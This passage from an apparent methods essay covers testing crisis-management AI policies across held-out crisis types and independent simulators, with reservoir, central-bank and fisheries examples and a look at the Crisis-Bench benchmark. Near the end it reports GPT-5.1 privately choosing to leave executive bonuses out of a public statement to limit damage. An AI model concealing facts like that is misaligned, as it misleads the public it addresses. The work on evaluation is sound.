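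The same problem arises within a single type. In *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021) worked with 97 projections of California's future climate. Neither the floods nor the droughts in a projection reliably followed its total annual streamflow, so labelling projections "wet" or "dry" would not have been enough. Instead, they used a clustering algorithm to group the projections by measured properties such as runoff and snowpack, then tried different splits of the groups into training and test sets.

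One of the properties was baseline regret, which is the difference in performance between the existing operating rules and a policy with perfect foresight. Policies trained on projections with high baseline regret did better than the others in both wetter and drier test futures. The choice of training scenarios can therefore change the result of a held-out test, so developers should publish both the training and the held-out scenarios. Clustering still requires some judgement, because the groups depend on which properties the developer chooses.

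### Leaving out one type at a time

Suppose a developer has simulators for six crisis types that differ in mechanism:

| Crisis type | What drives it | Typical intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory epidemic | Infected people infect their contacts | Restrict contact |
| Bank run | Depositors withdraw because they expect others to | Guarantee deposits |
| River flood | More water arrives than the channel can carry | Release reservoir water early |
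| Cascading blackout | Each failed power line shifts its load onto others | Cut power to some districts |
| Drought | Water use exceeds inflow for months | Ration water |
| Cyberattack | An opponent looks for weaknesses and adapts to the defence | Isolate computers |

Training on five of them and testing on the sixth gives one result. Leave-one-type-out testing repeats this until each type has been the test once. The developer also has to choose training settings, such as the size of the neural network, and needs separate crisis types for that choice. These are the validation types. A full round for the epidemic has four steps:

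1. Set the epidemic aside.
2. Train a policy with each candidate setting on four of the other five types, and score it on the fifth. Repeat until each of the five has been the validation type.
3. Keep the setting with the best average validation score, and use it to train a new policy on all five types.
4. Score that policy on the epidemic once, without retraining.

With ten candidate settings, each round takes 10 × 5 + 1 = 51 training runs, and all six rounds take 306. Using a single validation type in each round reduces the total to 6 × (10 + 1) = 66, but each round's setting is then chosen by how well it suits only one type of crisis.

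The six rounds produce six different policies, so their average score measures the training method. If the developer then trains a final policy on all six types, no unseen type is left to test it on. The average is reasonable but indirect evidence about the final policy, which has trained on one more type than each of the six.

The scores also need a common scale, because hospital bed-weeks can't be averaged with lost deposits. Cohen and colleagues measured their policies against both the existing rules and perfect foresight, and a simple version of this works across crisis types. It scores the existing rules 0 and perfect foresight 100. Suppose that in a flood the existing rules lose 200 units, perfect foresight loses 50 and the policy loses 110. The policy avoids 90 of the 150 units of loss that perfect foresight would avoid, so it scores 60. A policy that does worse than the existing rules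 gets a negative score.

Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the test score as the main result rather than the generalisation gap, which is zero for a policy that does equally badly everywhere.

### How the test type leaks into training

The most direct leak is using the test type to choose the policy. Developers usually save copies of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and keep the best one. Suppose the scores of 20 checkpoints on any one crisis type vary with a standard deviation of 5 points for reasons specific to that type. Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the test type then inflates the score by about 9 points on average (1.87 standard deviations), an effect called the optimiser's curse, and this gain would disappear on another type. If the developer does this in all six rounds, the overall average is also about 9 points too high.

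A claim that a policy generalises to new types of crisis requires validation scenarios of types not used in training. Choosing a policy by its results on new seeds of the training types selects the one that best fits familiar crises, which may not be the one that performs best in an unfamiliar crisis. Simon and colleagues tuned their training settings on newly generated networks, which is appropriate for a claim about new networks from the same generator.

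Choosing the policy with the highest validation score tends to inflate that score, so the final score has to come from another crisis type. If the developer changes the policy after a poor test score and tests it again on the same crisis type, that type is no longer held out. A dated log of every run on the test type lets readers check whether this happened.

Simulators for different crises may also share parts. Suppose the epidemic, drought and blackout simulators all use the same module for public compliance, and in that module people never tire of following orders. If the epidemic is held out, the policy can learn from droughts and blackouts that orders always work, and this error will raise its score in the epidemic. The developer can list the modules each simulator uses and give the held-out simulator its own version of any shared module.

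Knowledge of the test type can also enter through the reward formula. Developers often add small intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a technique called reward shaping. Suppose a developer plans to hold out bank runs and knows that early guarantees can stop them. If the developer adds a bonus for committing resources early in every type of crisis, the policy may do well in a bank run because the developer already knew what a bank run requires. Writing one reward rule for all six types before any training, and keeping it fixed through every round, limits this problem but can't remove it completely, since the developer in a leave-one-type-out design knows all the types from the start. If the policy is built on a language model, knowledge can also leak in through the model's training text, which may describe the held-out crisis.

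### Reservoirs and the record of floods and droughts

Reservoir operators face a similar problem because the past contains only one sequence of floods and droughts. They need empty space for floods and stored water for droughts. A computer can search for release rules that would have balanced the two well over past decades, but a rule can fit that one sequence too closely. *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small example from the Bansagar Dam in India. A policy trained in a simulator driven by the actual rainfall record did poorly on real data, and the paper suggests that the policy had overfitted to the record.

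Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020), in *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross‐Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting*, tested two remedies for overfitting at Folsom Reservoir in California. The first was to select policies by their scores on data kept out of training, as in cross-validation. The second was bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, which trains many policies on resampled versions of the record and combines them, so that no single sequence of events dominates. According to the README in *Data Repository for 'Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting'* (2020), they trained 30 decision-tree policies on the record from 1982 to 2016 and another 30 on resampled versions of it. They tested the policies on inflow sequences resampled from 1923 to 1981, with the help of a reconstruction of the river's annual flow back to the year 900.

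Selecting policies on validation data, together with some of the methods tested for combining policies, improved results for both water supply and flood risk with the same amount of computation. This supports using separate validation data even when the crisis type stays the same, though the finding comes from only one reservoir.

Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, optimised release rules for 14 California reservoirs using inflow forecasts from 2013 to 2023, and tested them by leaving out one year at a time. Each rule had only three parameters, which limits how much it can overfit the record. Average storage in the held-out test was mostly within 1–2% of its value when the rules were trained on every year.

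The results for floods were less reassuring. Rules trained on every year never released more water than the river downstream could safely carry, but in the held-out years three of the 14 reservoirs exceeded that limit, on 20 days in total. Nineteen of those days were in 2017, when several floods came in quick succession and the rules had not trained on anything of that size. These failures would not show up in average storage alone, but in the formula Taylor and colleagues used to score the rules, one such day cancels the entire reward for keeping a reservoir full throughout the period.

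Taylor and colleagues then capped how far each rule could raise the storage level, based on the size of floods between 1994 and 2013. When they repeated the test, no reservoir exceeded the safe limit, and average storage fell by only 4%. But they added the cap after seeing the rules fail in 2017, so 2017 was no longer an unseen year in the second test. A clean test would need another year with floods as large. The cap may well work in future floods, because it makes physical sense and uses older data.

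All of these reservoir tests stay within one kind of problem, and some of the rules still failed.

### How many types are enough

Return to the developer with six crisis types. Suppose the six rounds give these scores, each averaged over 1,000 episodes:

| Held-out type | Score |
|---|---|
| River flood | 74 |
| Respiratory epidemic | 68 |
| Drought | 65 |
| Cascading blackout | 59 |
| Bank run | 54 |
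| Cyberattack | 40 |
| Mean | 60 |

The standard deviation between types is 12. Within a type, suppose that single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 16. The uncertainty in the mean has one part from each source:

variance of the mean = 12²/6 + 16²/6,000 = 24 + 0.04

The square root is 4.9. For a 95% interval, the developer multiplies this by 2.57, the value from the t-distribution for six observations. The usual 1.96 would be too small, because the standard deviation between types is estimated from only six numbers. The interval is 60 ± 12.6, or roughly 47 to 73.

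A developer who treated all 6,000 episodes as independent would calculate an interval about 25 times too narrow. The standard deviation of a single episode, counting both sources of variation, is √(12² + 16²) = 20, which gives an interval of 1.96 × 20/√6,000, or ±0.5. This mistake is easy to make because statistical software will calculate the narrow interval from a plain list of episode scores. Episodes of the same crisis type share everything that makes the type easy or hard, so the developer learns almost nothing more about other types from the thousandth simulated bank run.

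More types help far more than more episodes:

| Held-out types | 95% interval with 10 episodes per type | 95% interval with 1,000 episodes per type |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±32.4 | ±29.8 |
| 6 | ±13.7 | ±12.6 |
| 10 | ±9.3 | ±8.6 |
| 20 | ±6.1 | ±5.6 |

Testing on 20 crisis types with ten episodes each gives an interval less than half as wide as testing on six types with 1,000 episodes each, and uses a thirtieth of the episodes. Building simulators for 20 types that differ in mechanism takes the most effort.

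Comparing two policies takes fewer crisis types than measuring one policy, as long as both are tested on the same types. A type that is hard for one policy is often hard for the other, so the difference between their scores tends to vary less than the scores do. If the differences have a standard deviation of 4 across the six types, the interval for the average difference is ±4.2.

Even the wider intervals may be too narrow in a leave-one-type-out design. Any two of the six policies share four of their five training types, so their scores are not fully independent. A developer who trains only one policy per round also can't tell whether a low score came from a hard crisis type or an unlucky training run. Several runs per round would help distinguish the two, but would multiply the computation needed.

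Some developers report successes and failures instead of scores. Suppose success means beating the existing rules, and the policy succeeds on all six held-out crisis types. If its true failure rate on new types were q, the chance of six successes would be (1 − q)⁶. This equals 0.05 when q = 0.39, so six out of six is still compatible with failing on up to 39% of new types, at a one-sided 95% limit. With one failure in six, the limit rises to 58%. The developer would need 29 successes out of 29 to bring it down to 10%.

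### What the types are a sample of

These calculations assume that the six types are a random sample from a single population of crisis types, and that the next crisis will come from the same population. Both assumptions are doubtful. Developers tend to pick types for which a simulator already exists, and simulators exist mostly for crises that have happened often enough to be understood. If those crises are also easier to manage, the average will be too high. Nobody can draw up a full list of crisis types to sample from, and new technologies and institutions keep creating new ones. The interval of ±12.6 is therefore better read as the minimum uncertainty.

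The developer can avoid the assumption by limiting the claim to these six types in these simulators. Differences between types then no longer add uncertainty. Each type's score is accurate to about ±1 point, and the average of the six to about ±0.4. These intervals are correct for the narrower claim but do not apply to a seventh type.

In either case, evaluators should report the score for the worst type next to the mean. In the example, the average of 60 includes a score of 40 for cyberattacks, so it is of little use to an official who expects a cyberattack. The worst score also gives a rough idea of how badly the policy could do on the next type. If that type comes from the same population as the six, there is a one in seven chance that it will score lower than all of them, because each of the seven is equally likely to be the lowest.

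The worst score depends on how many crisis types the developer tested. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, the lowest of six averages about 45 and the lowest of 20 about 38. A developer who tests more types therefore tends to report a lower worst score for an equally good policy, so worst scores are comparable only between policies tested on the same types.

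## Re-running the policy in an independently built simulator

A simulator may have an error that affects every scenario it produces, such as residents who never tire of restrictions. Testing the policy on held-out crisis types from the same simulator won't reveal that error. A developer can look for it by running the trained policy, unchanged, in a second simulator built by other people, as long as the second simulator doesn't have the same error.

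### How to run the test

The test has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy. Do not retrain it, adjust its thresholds or update the averages it uses to scale its inputs. If the policy is a language model, freeze the prompt and any stored notes too.
2. Map its observations and actions to those of the second simulator.
3. Run matched scenarios, with the same population, starting infections and unrestricted growth rate.
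4. Calculate the return in both simulators from the raw outcomes, using the same reward formula.
5. Report the in-model and off-model scores side by side, with the scores of a simple comparison policy.

Mapping takes the most judgement. Suppose the town's developer borrows a model of 100,000 individual residents from another team. The policy needs a weekly count of infected people, which the borrowed model can supply. The actions are harder to translate. In the town's equations, a lockdown sets the infection rate to 0.3, but in the borrowed model the developer has to decide which schools, workplaces and shops close. That decision should follow what the council means by a lockdown. If the developer adjusted the closures until the infection rate was 0.3, the second simulator would share the first one's assumption about how well lockdowns work, and the test could not check that assumption.

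A mistake in the mapping can look like a failure of the policy. Running two trivial policies, one that never restricts anything and one that always locks down, helps catch such mistakes. If the epidemic in the second simulator is worse under permanent lockdown than under no restrictions, the developer has probably mixed up the action codes.

The two programs use randomness differently, so the developer can't match random events one by one and should average over many runs in each simulator. As with the generalisation gap, the comparison policy shows how much of any remaining drop may be due to a harsher epidemic.

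### A three-by-three table

With three simulators, a developer can train one policy in each and score every policy in all three. Suppose the town's three simulators are its equations, the borrowed model of individuals and a world model. The invented scores below use the earlier scale, where the existing rules score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The developer has to calculate both endpoints separately for each simulator.

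| Policy trained in | Score in the equations | Score in the model of individuals | Score in the world model | Average off-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 75 | 58 | 61 | 59.5 |
| Model of individuals | 55 | 70 | 52 | 53.5 |
| World model | 44 | 38 | 82 | 41 |

The in-model scores lie on the diagonal. The policy from the world model has the highest of these, 82, but the lowest average off-model score, 41. The policy from the equations scores 15.5 points lower outside its own simulator, and the policy from the model of individuals scores 16.5 points lower.

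A score can fall across a row because the policy is poor or because the new simulator is harder. Comparing scores down a column avoids this ambiguity, since every policy in a column faces the same simulator. In the model of individuals, the policy trained there scores 70, which puts the policy from the equations 12 points behind and the policy from the world model 32 behind. Averaged over the two simulators each policy did not train in, the policy from the world model still comes last, 31.5 points behind the policies trained in those simulators, compared with 25 for the policy from the model of individuals and 16.5 for the policy from the equations.

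All nine scores are above zero, so each policy beats the existing rules in every simulator. This is a weaker claim than a score of 82 would imply, but it is better supported.

If the developer now picks the policy from the equations because it has the best off-model average, that average of 59.5 is likely to be inflated, as the best of several validation scores tends to be. An unbiased estimate would require testing the policy in a fourth simulator.

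To find out why a policy fails, which the table does not show, the developer can replay one fixed sequence of interventions in two simulators and look for the first week in which the results differ. If they first differ at the start of the second lockdown, the simulators model people's response to a repeated lockdown differently, and the developer knows to look for evidence of that response in real records.

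### One simulator for training and testing

Recent studies of epidemic policies often change the test conditions but keep the same simulator. In *Neetyabhas*, Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a model of 1,000 people who each decide whether to wear masks, get vaccinated and go shopping. Once a week for 100 days, the policy sets the start and end dates for a lockdown and for vaccinating each of three age groups.

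Their experiments cover five levels of mask and vaccine supply, three levels of initial infection, and three levels of noise in the policy's observations and in the execution of its orders. They ran each of the 45 combinations three times. The noise is useful because real case counts are inaccurate and some people ignore orders. But every run uses the same 1,000 people and the same rules of behaviour, so the experiments can't show whether those rules are right.

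The learned policies vaccinated people aged 18 to 59 first because they travelled most, but Venugopalan and colleagues note that the usual practice is to start with older people. The policies' advice could be a real discovery, or it could depend on the model's daily schedules, which count everyone over 30 as employed, so that even an 85-year-old goes to the office. Re-running the policies in a second simulator that includes retired people would test this directly.

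Chen and Zilka also trained and scored their policy in one simulator, which adds random noise to equations for five groups of people. They extended the work to polio, influenza and measles by changing the simulator's parameters. For example, they set the transmission rate to 1.75 times that of COVID-19 for polio, 0.5 times for influenza and 4.5 times for measles. The equations and the assumed effects of interventions stayed the same.

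Chen and Zilka had two other simulators, one that follows individuals, based on the design of Ohi and colleagues, and one with equations for three groups, based on the design of Wan and colleagues. They used these only to compare how well each type of simulator reproduced infections in six countries. Their own simulator missed the recorded total by 29% to 91%, depending on the country. The other two were off by factors of about 150 to 5,500, so Chen and Zilka dropped them.

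Simulators that far from the record would be a poor test of a policy at national scale. However, the measles study is about a community of 1,000 people. Chen and Zilka rejected the model of individuals partly because it takes too long to run for a whole country, which would not be a problem for so small a community. They could therefore have used it to check, with fairly little computation, their finding that a fall in vaccination coverage from 85% to 80% triples the economic losses.

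### Six policies scored twice

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests six epidemic policies in two simulators and reports both sets of scores. The paper's own policy is a language model that reads surveillance data and public-health guidelines and proposes interventions for each US state. A world model predicts how hospital admissions would change under each proposal. After each batch of simulated epidemics, an analysis module writes short lessons about how different kinds of state responded, and the policy looks up the relevant ones in later decisions.

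The second simulator is a set of epidemic equations for each state, linked by data on travel between states. It has the town's three groups, plus people who are incubating the virus and people without symptoms. Memon and colleagues used it to simulate 150 epidemics in 40 states, each lasting 183 days, and trained the world model on them.

Three of the six policies come from older methods. Two use reinforcement learning, and the third evolves decision rules through mutation and selection. Memon and colleagues trained all three in the world model. The other three are versions of their own policy: the basic language model, the same model with a fixed library of guidelines and statistical tools, and the full version with lessons.

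They scored each of the six policies in ten states that the world model had not trained on. The score is the percentage by which the policy reduces hospital admissions over eight weeks, compared with a reference policy based on historical interventions. They then checked that the equations reproduced the original simulated epidemics exactly, and ran all six policies again using the equations.

| Policy | Reduction in the world model | Reduction in the equations | Off-model score divided by in-model score |
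|---|---|---|---|
| EpiPolicy-RL (reinforcement learning) | 8.2% | 8.0% | 0.98 |
| ADIOS (evolved rules) | 12.5% | 12.1% | 0.97 |
| EpidRLearn (reinforcement learning) | 13.9% | 14.7% | 1.06 |
| Basic language model | 17.1% | 18.3% | 1.07 |
| Language model with fixed library | 17.8% | 19.6% | 1.10 |
| Language model with lessons | 22.0% | 25.5% | 1.16 |

The policies rank in the same order in both simulators, and none scores more than 3% lower in the equation-based simulator than in the world model. The full version beats the best older method by 58% in the world model and by 73% in the equation-based simulator. Memon and colleagues conclude that the world model understates their policy's advantage.

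Ratios above 1 are a little surprising, because choosing policies by their in-model scores normally inflates those scores. This may be partly because the language model generates interventions from general guidelines and has less opportunity than a reinforcement learner to adapt to the world model's errors. That can't be the whole explanation, since one of the reinforcement learning methods also has a ratio above 1. The published ratios have no margins of error, so the smaller differences between them may be due to chance.

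The choice of scenarios affected the scores more than the change of simulator. In a separate experiment, Memon and colleagues used the equations to score three policies on a different subset of runs. The basic language model reduced admissions by 36.5%, twice its result in the table, and the version with lessons reduced them by 39.3%. The lessons therefore added 2.8 percentage points, compared with 7.2 in the table. A simple rule that set restrictions in proportion to the severity of the outbreak, with no language model, reduced admissions by 21.4% at about the same average level of restriction.

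### What the second score can't check

The experiment is good evidence that the gains do not come mainly from exploiting the world model's mistakes. If they did, the scores would have fallen when the equations replaced the network.

The test can't detect errors in the equations themselves, because the world model was trained on their output. If the equations leave out fatigue with restrictions, for example, the world model will leave it out too. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that both evaluations depend on simulation, and list such fatigue among the problems a real deployment would face.

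Their largest result was not scored in a second simulator. In a world model trained on real US records from December 2020 to September 2021, the full learned policy reduced admissions in the Omicron wave of early 2022 by 59.3% compared with the historical interventions. The model predicted 406 admissions per 100,000 people over eight weeks under the historical interventions, 1,544 with no interventions, and about 165 under the learned policy. The last figure depends entirely on one neural network's prediction of how the epidemic would have responded to interventions that states did not make.

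Memon and colleagues point out that real data have no known equations behind them, so they could not repeat the test they had used for the simulated epidemics. They could still have done a weaker test by running the policy in another team's model of the same states, fitted to the same period. Agreement would not have proved the 59.3% figure correct, but a large disagreement would have been a useful warning.

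### Lessons that did and did not transfer

Memon and colleagues also tested whether lessons from simulated epidemics in California and New York help in other states, using the equations to score the results. The lessons reduced admissions by 9.0% compared with the basic language model, with an improvement in all 12 repetitions, and by 4.3% compared with the version that had only the fixed library, with an improvement in 11 of the 12. The states and the scoring simulator both differed from those used to collect the lessons, so this is stronger evidence than a test in new states alone would provide. However, the disease and the equations behind it were the same.

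Lessons from the Omicron wave did not transfer to a simulated first wave, in which nobody was immune. When Memon and colleagues applied them there, average admissions rose by 12.1%. They explain that extra restrictions achieved little during Omicron, so the lessons understated the effect of restrictions in a first wave and the policy responded too weakly.

However, the experiment changed both the wave and the simulator. The Omicron lessons came from the world model trained on real US records, while the first wave was run in the one trained on simulated epidemics. The 12.1% could therefore reflect either change or both. An appendix to the paper gives a second explanation, based on differences between the simulators. The model trained on real records predicted too many Omicron admissions, and one of the lessons corrected for this by scaling its estimates down. The model trained on simulated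 epidemics already predicted too few, so the same correction made its error larger. If that is right, the lesson partly reflected a fault in the simulator it came from.

The average also comes from only five states:

| State | Change in admissions with the Omicron lessons |
|---|---|
| Nevada | +29.5% |
| Washington | +5.7% |
| Kansas | +1.0% |
| Minnesota | −1.4% |
| South Carolina | −7.5% |

Nevada accounts for 80% of the total increase, and without it the average would have risen by 3.6%. A developer could separate the two causes by running two more versions of the test, one changing only the wave and the other only the simulator.

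### Degrees of independence

Two simulators described as "independent" can differ in five ways, and the more ways they differ, the more kinds of error the second one can expose.

| What differs | Errors the second simulator can expose | Errors the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Anything in the data or the design |
| Training data | Quirks of one sample of records | Gaps in the source of both samples |
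| Equations or network design | A wrong form for the effect of an intervention | Assumptions that one team built into both |
| Authors | One team's habits and blind spots | Published estimates that both teams copied |
| Source data | Recording errors in one dataset | Beliefs common to the whole field |

The first row applies only to simulators that learn from data. In a simulator built from equations, a new seed changes only the chance events.

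Two simulators may differ in some of these ways but not others. In the test by Memon and colleagues, the two simulators have completely different designs, but one learned from the other and the same team ran both. Chen and Zilka belong to a different team and use another type of simulator, but both teams took their records of real interventions from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. The tracker records official measures, so if people in some places ignored the rules, simulators from both teams could misjudge the effect of those rules in the same direction. Before calling a second simulator independent, a developer should trace the source of each simulator's estimate of how well interventions work.

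Simulators that differ only in their seeds tend to make the same errors. Memon and colleagues trained five copies of their world model from different seeds. The copies' predictions disagreed most where the forecasts were least accurate, so disagreement was a useful warning sign. But the ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained only about 68%.

### A weak test that still halved the scores

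Even slightly different simulators can expose a serious problem. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *EVOL*, trained a policy that recommends the order in which a student should practise concepts. Their simulator is a neural network trained on students' past answers to predict how practice changes what a student knows. For each student in the training set, a search program tried up to 3,000 sequences in the simulator and kept the best one. The policy learned to imitate those sequences, then improved through further training in the simulator.

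To test the policies, Bang and colleagues trained four more copies of the simulator with the same design but new seeds and different subsets of the same student records. The copies predicted answers about as accurately as the original, but their rankings of how well a student knew each concept had a correlation of only 0.62 between copies. The frozen policies recommended sequences of ten concepts, and each copy predicted how much the student would learn, with a score of 1 meaning complete mastery of every target concept.

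| Policy | Score in the original simulator | Average score in the four copies |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of EVOL | 0.630 | 0.341 |
| Reinforcement learning without example sequences | 0.558 | 0.250 |

The best policy lost 46% of its score and the reinforcement learning policy lost 55%. Only one pair of the ten policies tested swapped places in the ranking. Judging by these copies, a developer could have used the in-model scores to identify the better method, but a school using them to estimate how much its students would learn would have expected almost twice the benefit that the copies predicted.

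Bang and colleagues did not train a policy inside each copy, so the cross-test table has no results for policies trained and tested in the same copy. Some of the drop may have occurred because less improvement was possible in the copies. The policies also still took each student's starting knowledge from the original simulator, which may have made their recommendations fit the copies less well.

The scores fell much further in this study than in the one by Memon and colleagues, although its simulators were more alike in design. One possible reason is that this study had many more possible sequences. There are about 6 × 10^19 ways to choose and order ten of 100 concepts, so a search has many chances to find a sequence that happens to suit one simulator. The epidemic policies in the six-way comparison had only five levels of restriction over eight weeks. If they set the level each week, there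 are fewer than 400,000 possible sequences for each state.

### How much false gain survives a second test

The earlier example with 100 policies shows why shared errors matter. The winning policy scored about 75 in the simulator, but its real value was 50.

Suppose the developer runs the winner in a second simulator whose errors are just as large, and the errors of the two simulators have a correlation of ρ. For normally distributed errors, the second simulator's average error for a policy is ρ times the first simulator's error for it:

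average error in second simulator = ρ × error in first simulator

With a correlation of 0.6, the winner keeps 0.6 × 25 = 15 points of its false gain and scores about 65.

| Correlation between errors | Winner's average score in the second simulator | False gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 65.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.9 | 72.6 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 75.1 | 25.1 |

The fall from 75 to 65 removed only 10 of the 25 points of overstatement, but a developer might think it had removed them all. More simulators of the same kind would not help. If ten of them each had errors correlated at 0.6 with the first simulator's, the winner's average score across all ten would still be about 65.

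A ratio close to 1 may therefore mean either that the policy had no false gain to lose or that the two simulators share most of their errors. In this example, a ratio of 0.97 would correspond to a correlation of 0.91 and a remaining false gain of almost 23 points. The six epidemic policies may have a much smaller false gain, since real differences between them probably explain part of their ranking. But their two simulators are closely related, so the ratios alone can't show whether they do.

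The developer can't measure the correlation between the two simulators' errors from the simulators alone. If policies that score well in one also score well in the other, the policies may be good, or both simulators may overestimate their performance. The developer needs outcomes from real crises to tell which. Without them, the developer can report how the result would change under several plausible correlations.

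### Interest-rate rules in rival economic models

Economists ran this kind of test long before the recent work on epidemics. A central bank can set its interest rate by a rule based on inflation and the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. Researchers use a model of the economy to find the rule that keeps both stable, but they disagree about which model is right.

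Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, took rules that worked best in one model of the US economy and ran them in others. They used four models, including a large one that Federal Reserve staff had built. The simple rules that did best adjust the current interest rate by an amount that depends on inflation and the output gap:

i(t) = i(t−1) + a · [π(t) − π*] + b · y(t)

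Here i is the interest rate, π is average inflation over the past year, π* is the inflation target and y is the output gap. When the researchers chose the numbers a and b using one model, the rule also came close to the best achievable results in the other three.

More complicated rules, which respond to extra variables or to earlier values of inflation and output, gained very little in the model they were developed in and tended to do poorly in the others. Their extra parameters let them fit the details of one model. A neural network has far more parameters than any of these rules, so a developer of a crisis policy should also cross-test a simple rule. If the simple rule scores slightly lower than the network in the original simulator but higher in the independent one, it may be the safer choice.

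All four models assume that people form rational expectations, meaning that they understand how the economy works and anticipate what the central bank will do. Under this assumption, gradual changes in interest rates work well, because businesses and households react as soon as they expect further changes.

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust monetary policy with competing reference models*, used a wider range of models, including one in which people look only at the past. In that model nobody reacts until interest rates have moved, so a rule that relies on expectations can respond too late and then overcorrect. Some rules that were optimal in a forward-looking model made this economy unstable, with swings that grew without limit. Agreement among the four earlier models had therefore depended partly on their shared assumption that people look ahead.

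Levin and Williams also looked for compromise rules that performed acceptably in every model. They found some when the central bank cared about both inflation and output, but none when it cared only about inflation. So whether a robust policy exists can depend on the reward formula. For the town, a developer could repeat the cross-test with a higher and a lower penalty for restrictions before concluding that no policy works in all three simulators.

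If the developer optimises a compromise rule over all the available simulators, every score is an in-model score. The developer should therefore keep one simulator out of training, just as leave-one-type-out testing keeps out one crisis type.

### Fishing quotas and implausible oceans

Fisheries scientists test policies in many simulators to help them choose one, a procedure called management strategy evaluation. The policy, or management strategy, uses data such as catches and survey counts to make a decision such as next year's catch limit. Each simulator, called an operating model, represents the fish population, the fishing fleet and the errors in the data. Scientists run every candidate policy in every operating model for decades of simulated fishing.

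*Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2016) sets out best practice for the method. The policy receives only the noisy data that an operating model generates, never the true number of fish, so it cannot use knowledge that a real manager would lack. Scientists also fit the operating models to past data, so that a model that cannot reproduce the known history of a fishery gets less weight than one that can.

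Scientists divide the operating models into two sets. The reference set covers the most plausible possibilities that have a large effect on the results, such as different assumptions about how fast the population grows. The robustness set covers less likely but still credible possibilities. The scientists choose a policy mainly by its results in the reference set, then use the robustness set to check that it does not fail badly in unusual conditions.

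The town's developer could organise simulators in the same way:

| Set | Possible simulators for the town | What the policy has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Slow, medium and fast viruses, each with high or moderate compliance | A better average return than the existing rules |
| Robustness | Loss of immunity after two months, a second lockdown that works half as well, a failure in case reporting for three weeks | No collapse of hospital care in any simulator |

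The two standards prevent an unlikely simulator from dominating the choice. Demanding the best possible return in every simulator might produce a policy so cautious that it imposed restrictions all year. If the developer instead averaged the results from all the simulators, good results in most of them could hide a disaster in an unusual one. The developer should assign simulators to the sets before seeing any scores, to avoid the temptation to call a simulator implausible after the preferred policy has failed in it.

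The operating models for a fishery are often variations of one population model, fitted to the same catch records. Their errors can then be closely correlated, so 20 such models may provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones. The same problem applies to a developer who builds 20 versions of the town's equations, and one model from another team could add more evidence than ten more versions.

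Fisheries managers can also plan for conditions that none of the operating models describes. Punt and colleagues discuss rules for "exceptional circumstances", which tell managers when to stop relying on the policy and review it, for example when a survey finds far fewer fish than any simulation predicted. The town's council could adopt a similar rule and return the decision to its health officials as soon as hospital admissions fall outside the simulators' range.

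## When language models play the world and the judge

Simulations built from language models often lack the independence that makes a second simulator useful, because one model may write the crisis, play the public and grade the policy's response. Using several models from one developer's line, such as OpenAI's GPT series, can cause the same problem. If a model has wrongly learned that an apology calms an angry crowd, the crowd it plays will calm down after an apology, and the judge it plays will give the apology a high mark.

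### Seven days in Crisis-Bench

Crisis-Bench, the public-relations benchmark by Lin and colleagues, shows how the roles fit together. It contains 80 company scandals in eight industries. People wrote a one-line seed for each scandal, such as a space heater with a faulty safety sensor. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, expanded each seed into a storyline with a list of true facts, a record of who knows which facts, and 15 possible events. People then checked the storylines for consistency. Each simulated day has four steps:

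1. The router, a language model, picks the next event from the pool. The event can reveal a new fact to the company, leak a company secret to the public, or add a public reaction such as a protest. Many events have a written condition, such as the company denying responsibility, and the router decides whether the company's last statement meets it.
2. The policy under test, also a language model, reads everything the company knows and writes a public statement. It can order recalls, pay compensation or dismiss executives. It also lists which secrets the statement gives away.
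3. The adjudicator, a third language-model role, sees only public information. It marks the statement from 0 to 10 for accountability, transparency, empathy and the cost of the promised remedies. It also rates the severity of the crisis and the strength of the public evidence, each from 0 to 1.
4. Code converts these six numbers into a change in the share price, which starts at $100.

In one storyline, a leak showed that a student-loan company had overcharged about 47,000 borrowers. GPT-5.1 blamed a "configuration error in a legacy system" and promised refunds. In its private notes, it wrote that it avoided mentioning executive bonuses because they would do more damage.

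The price formula adds four penalties or rewards. A statement close to the benchmark's averages would have marks of 6 for accountability, transparency and empathy, 7 for cost, a severity of 0.9 and an evidence level of 0.85.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved crisis | −1.4 × (10^0.9 − 1) | −9.72 |
| Public trust | 1.2 × [0.25 × (6 + 6) − 1.2 × (e^0.85 − 1) × (10 − 6)] | −4.12 |
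| Cost of remedies | −1.75 × (10^0.7 − 1) | −7.02 |
| Vagueness | 10 × 0.9 × ln(7/10) | −3.21 |
| Total | | −24.07 |

Lin and colleagues then rescale the total because the raw formula left the models' final prices too close together. Their printed rescaling formula always gives a positive number, so no price could fall, yet every model tested finished below $100 on average. The code presumably reverses the signs, which would make the day's loss 0.125 × e^(0.175 × 24.07), or $8.44.

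If the accountability score were 7 instead of 6, the loss would be $5.71. Over seven such days, that one-point difference adds up to about $19, more than the gap between the benchmark's best and sixth-best models.

The rescaling can also change which policy wins. A policy with raw losses of 20 on each of two days has a rescaled total of $8.28, while a policy with raw losses of 10 and 28 has a rescaled total of $17.51, even though its raw total is smaller (38 rather than 40). Code applies the formula consistently, but the ranking still depends on which formula people choose.

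### One model in three roles

GPT-5-mini is both the router and the adjudicator in Crisis-Bench, and it is also one of the 12 models tested. These are the four models with the highest final share prices:

| Model | Accountability | Empathy | Final public trust (out of 100) | Final share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 68.7 | $68.44 |
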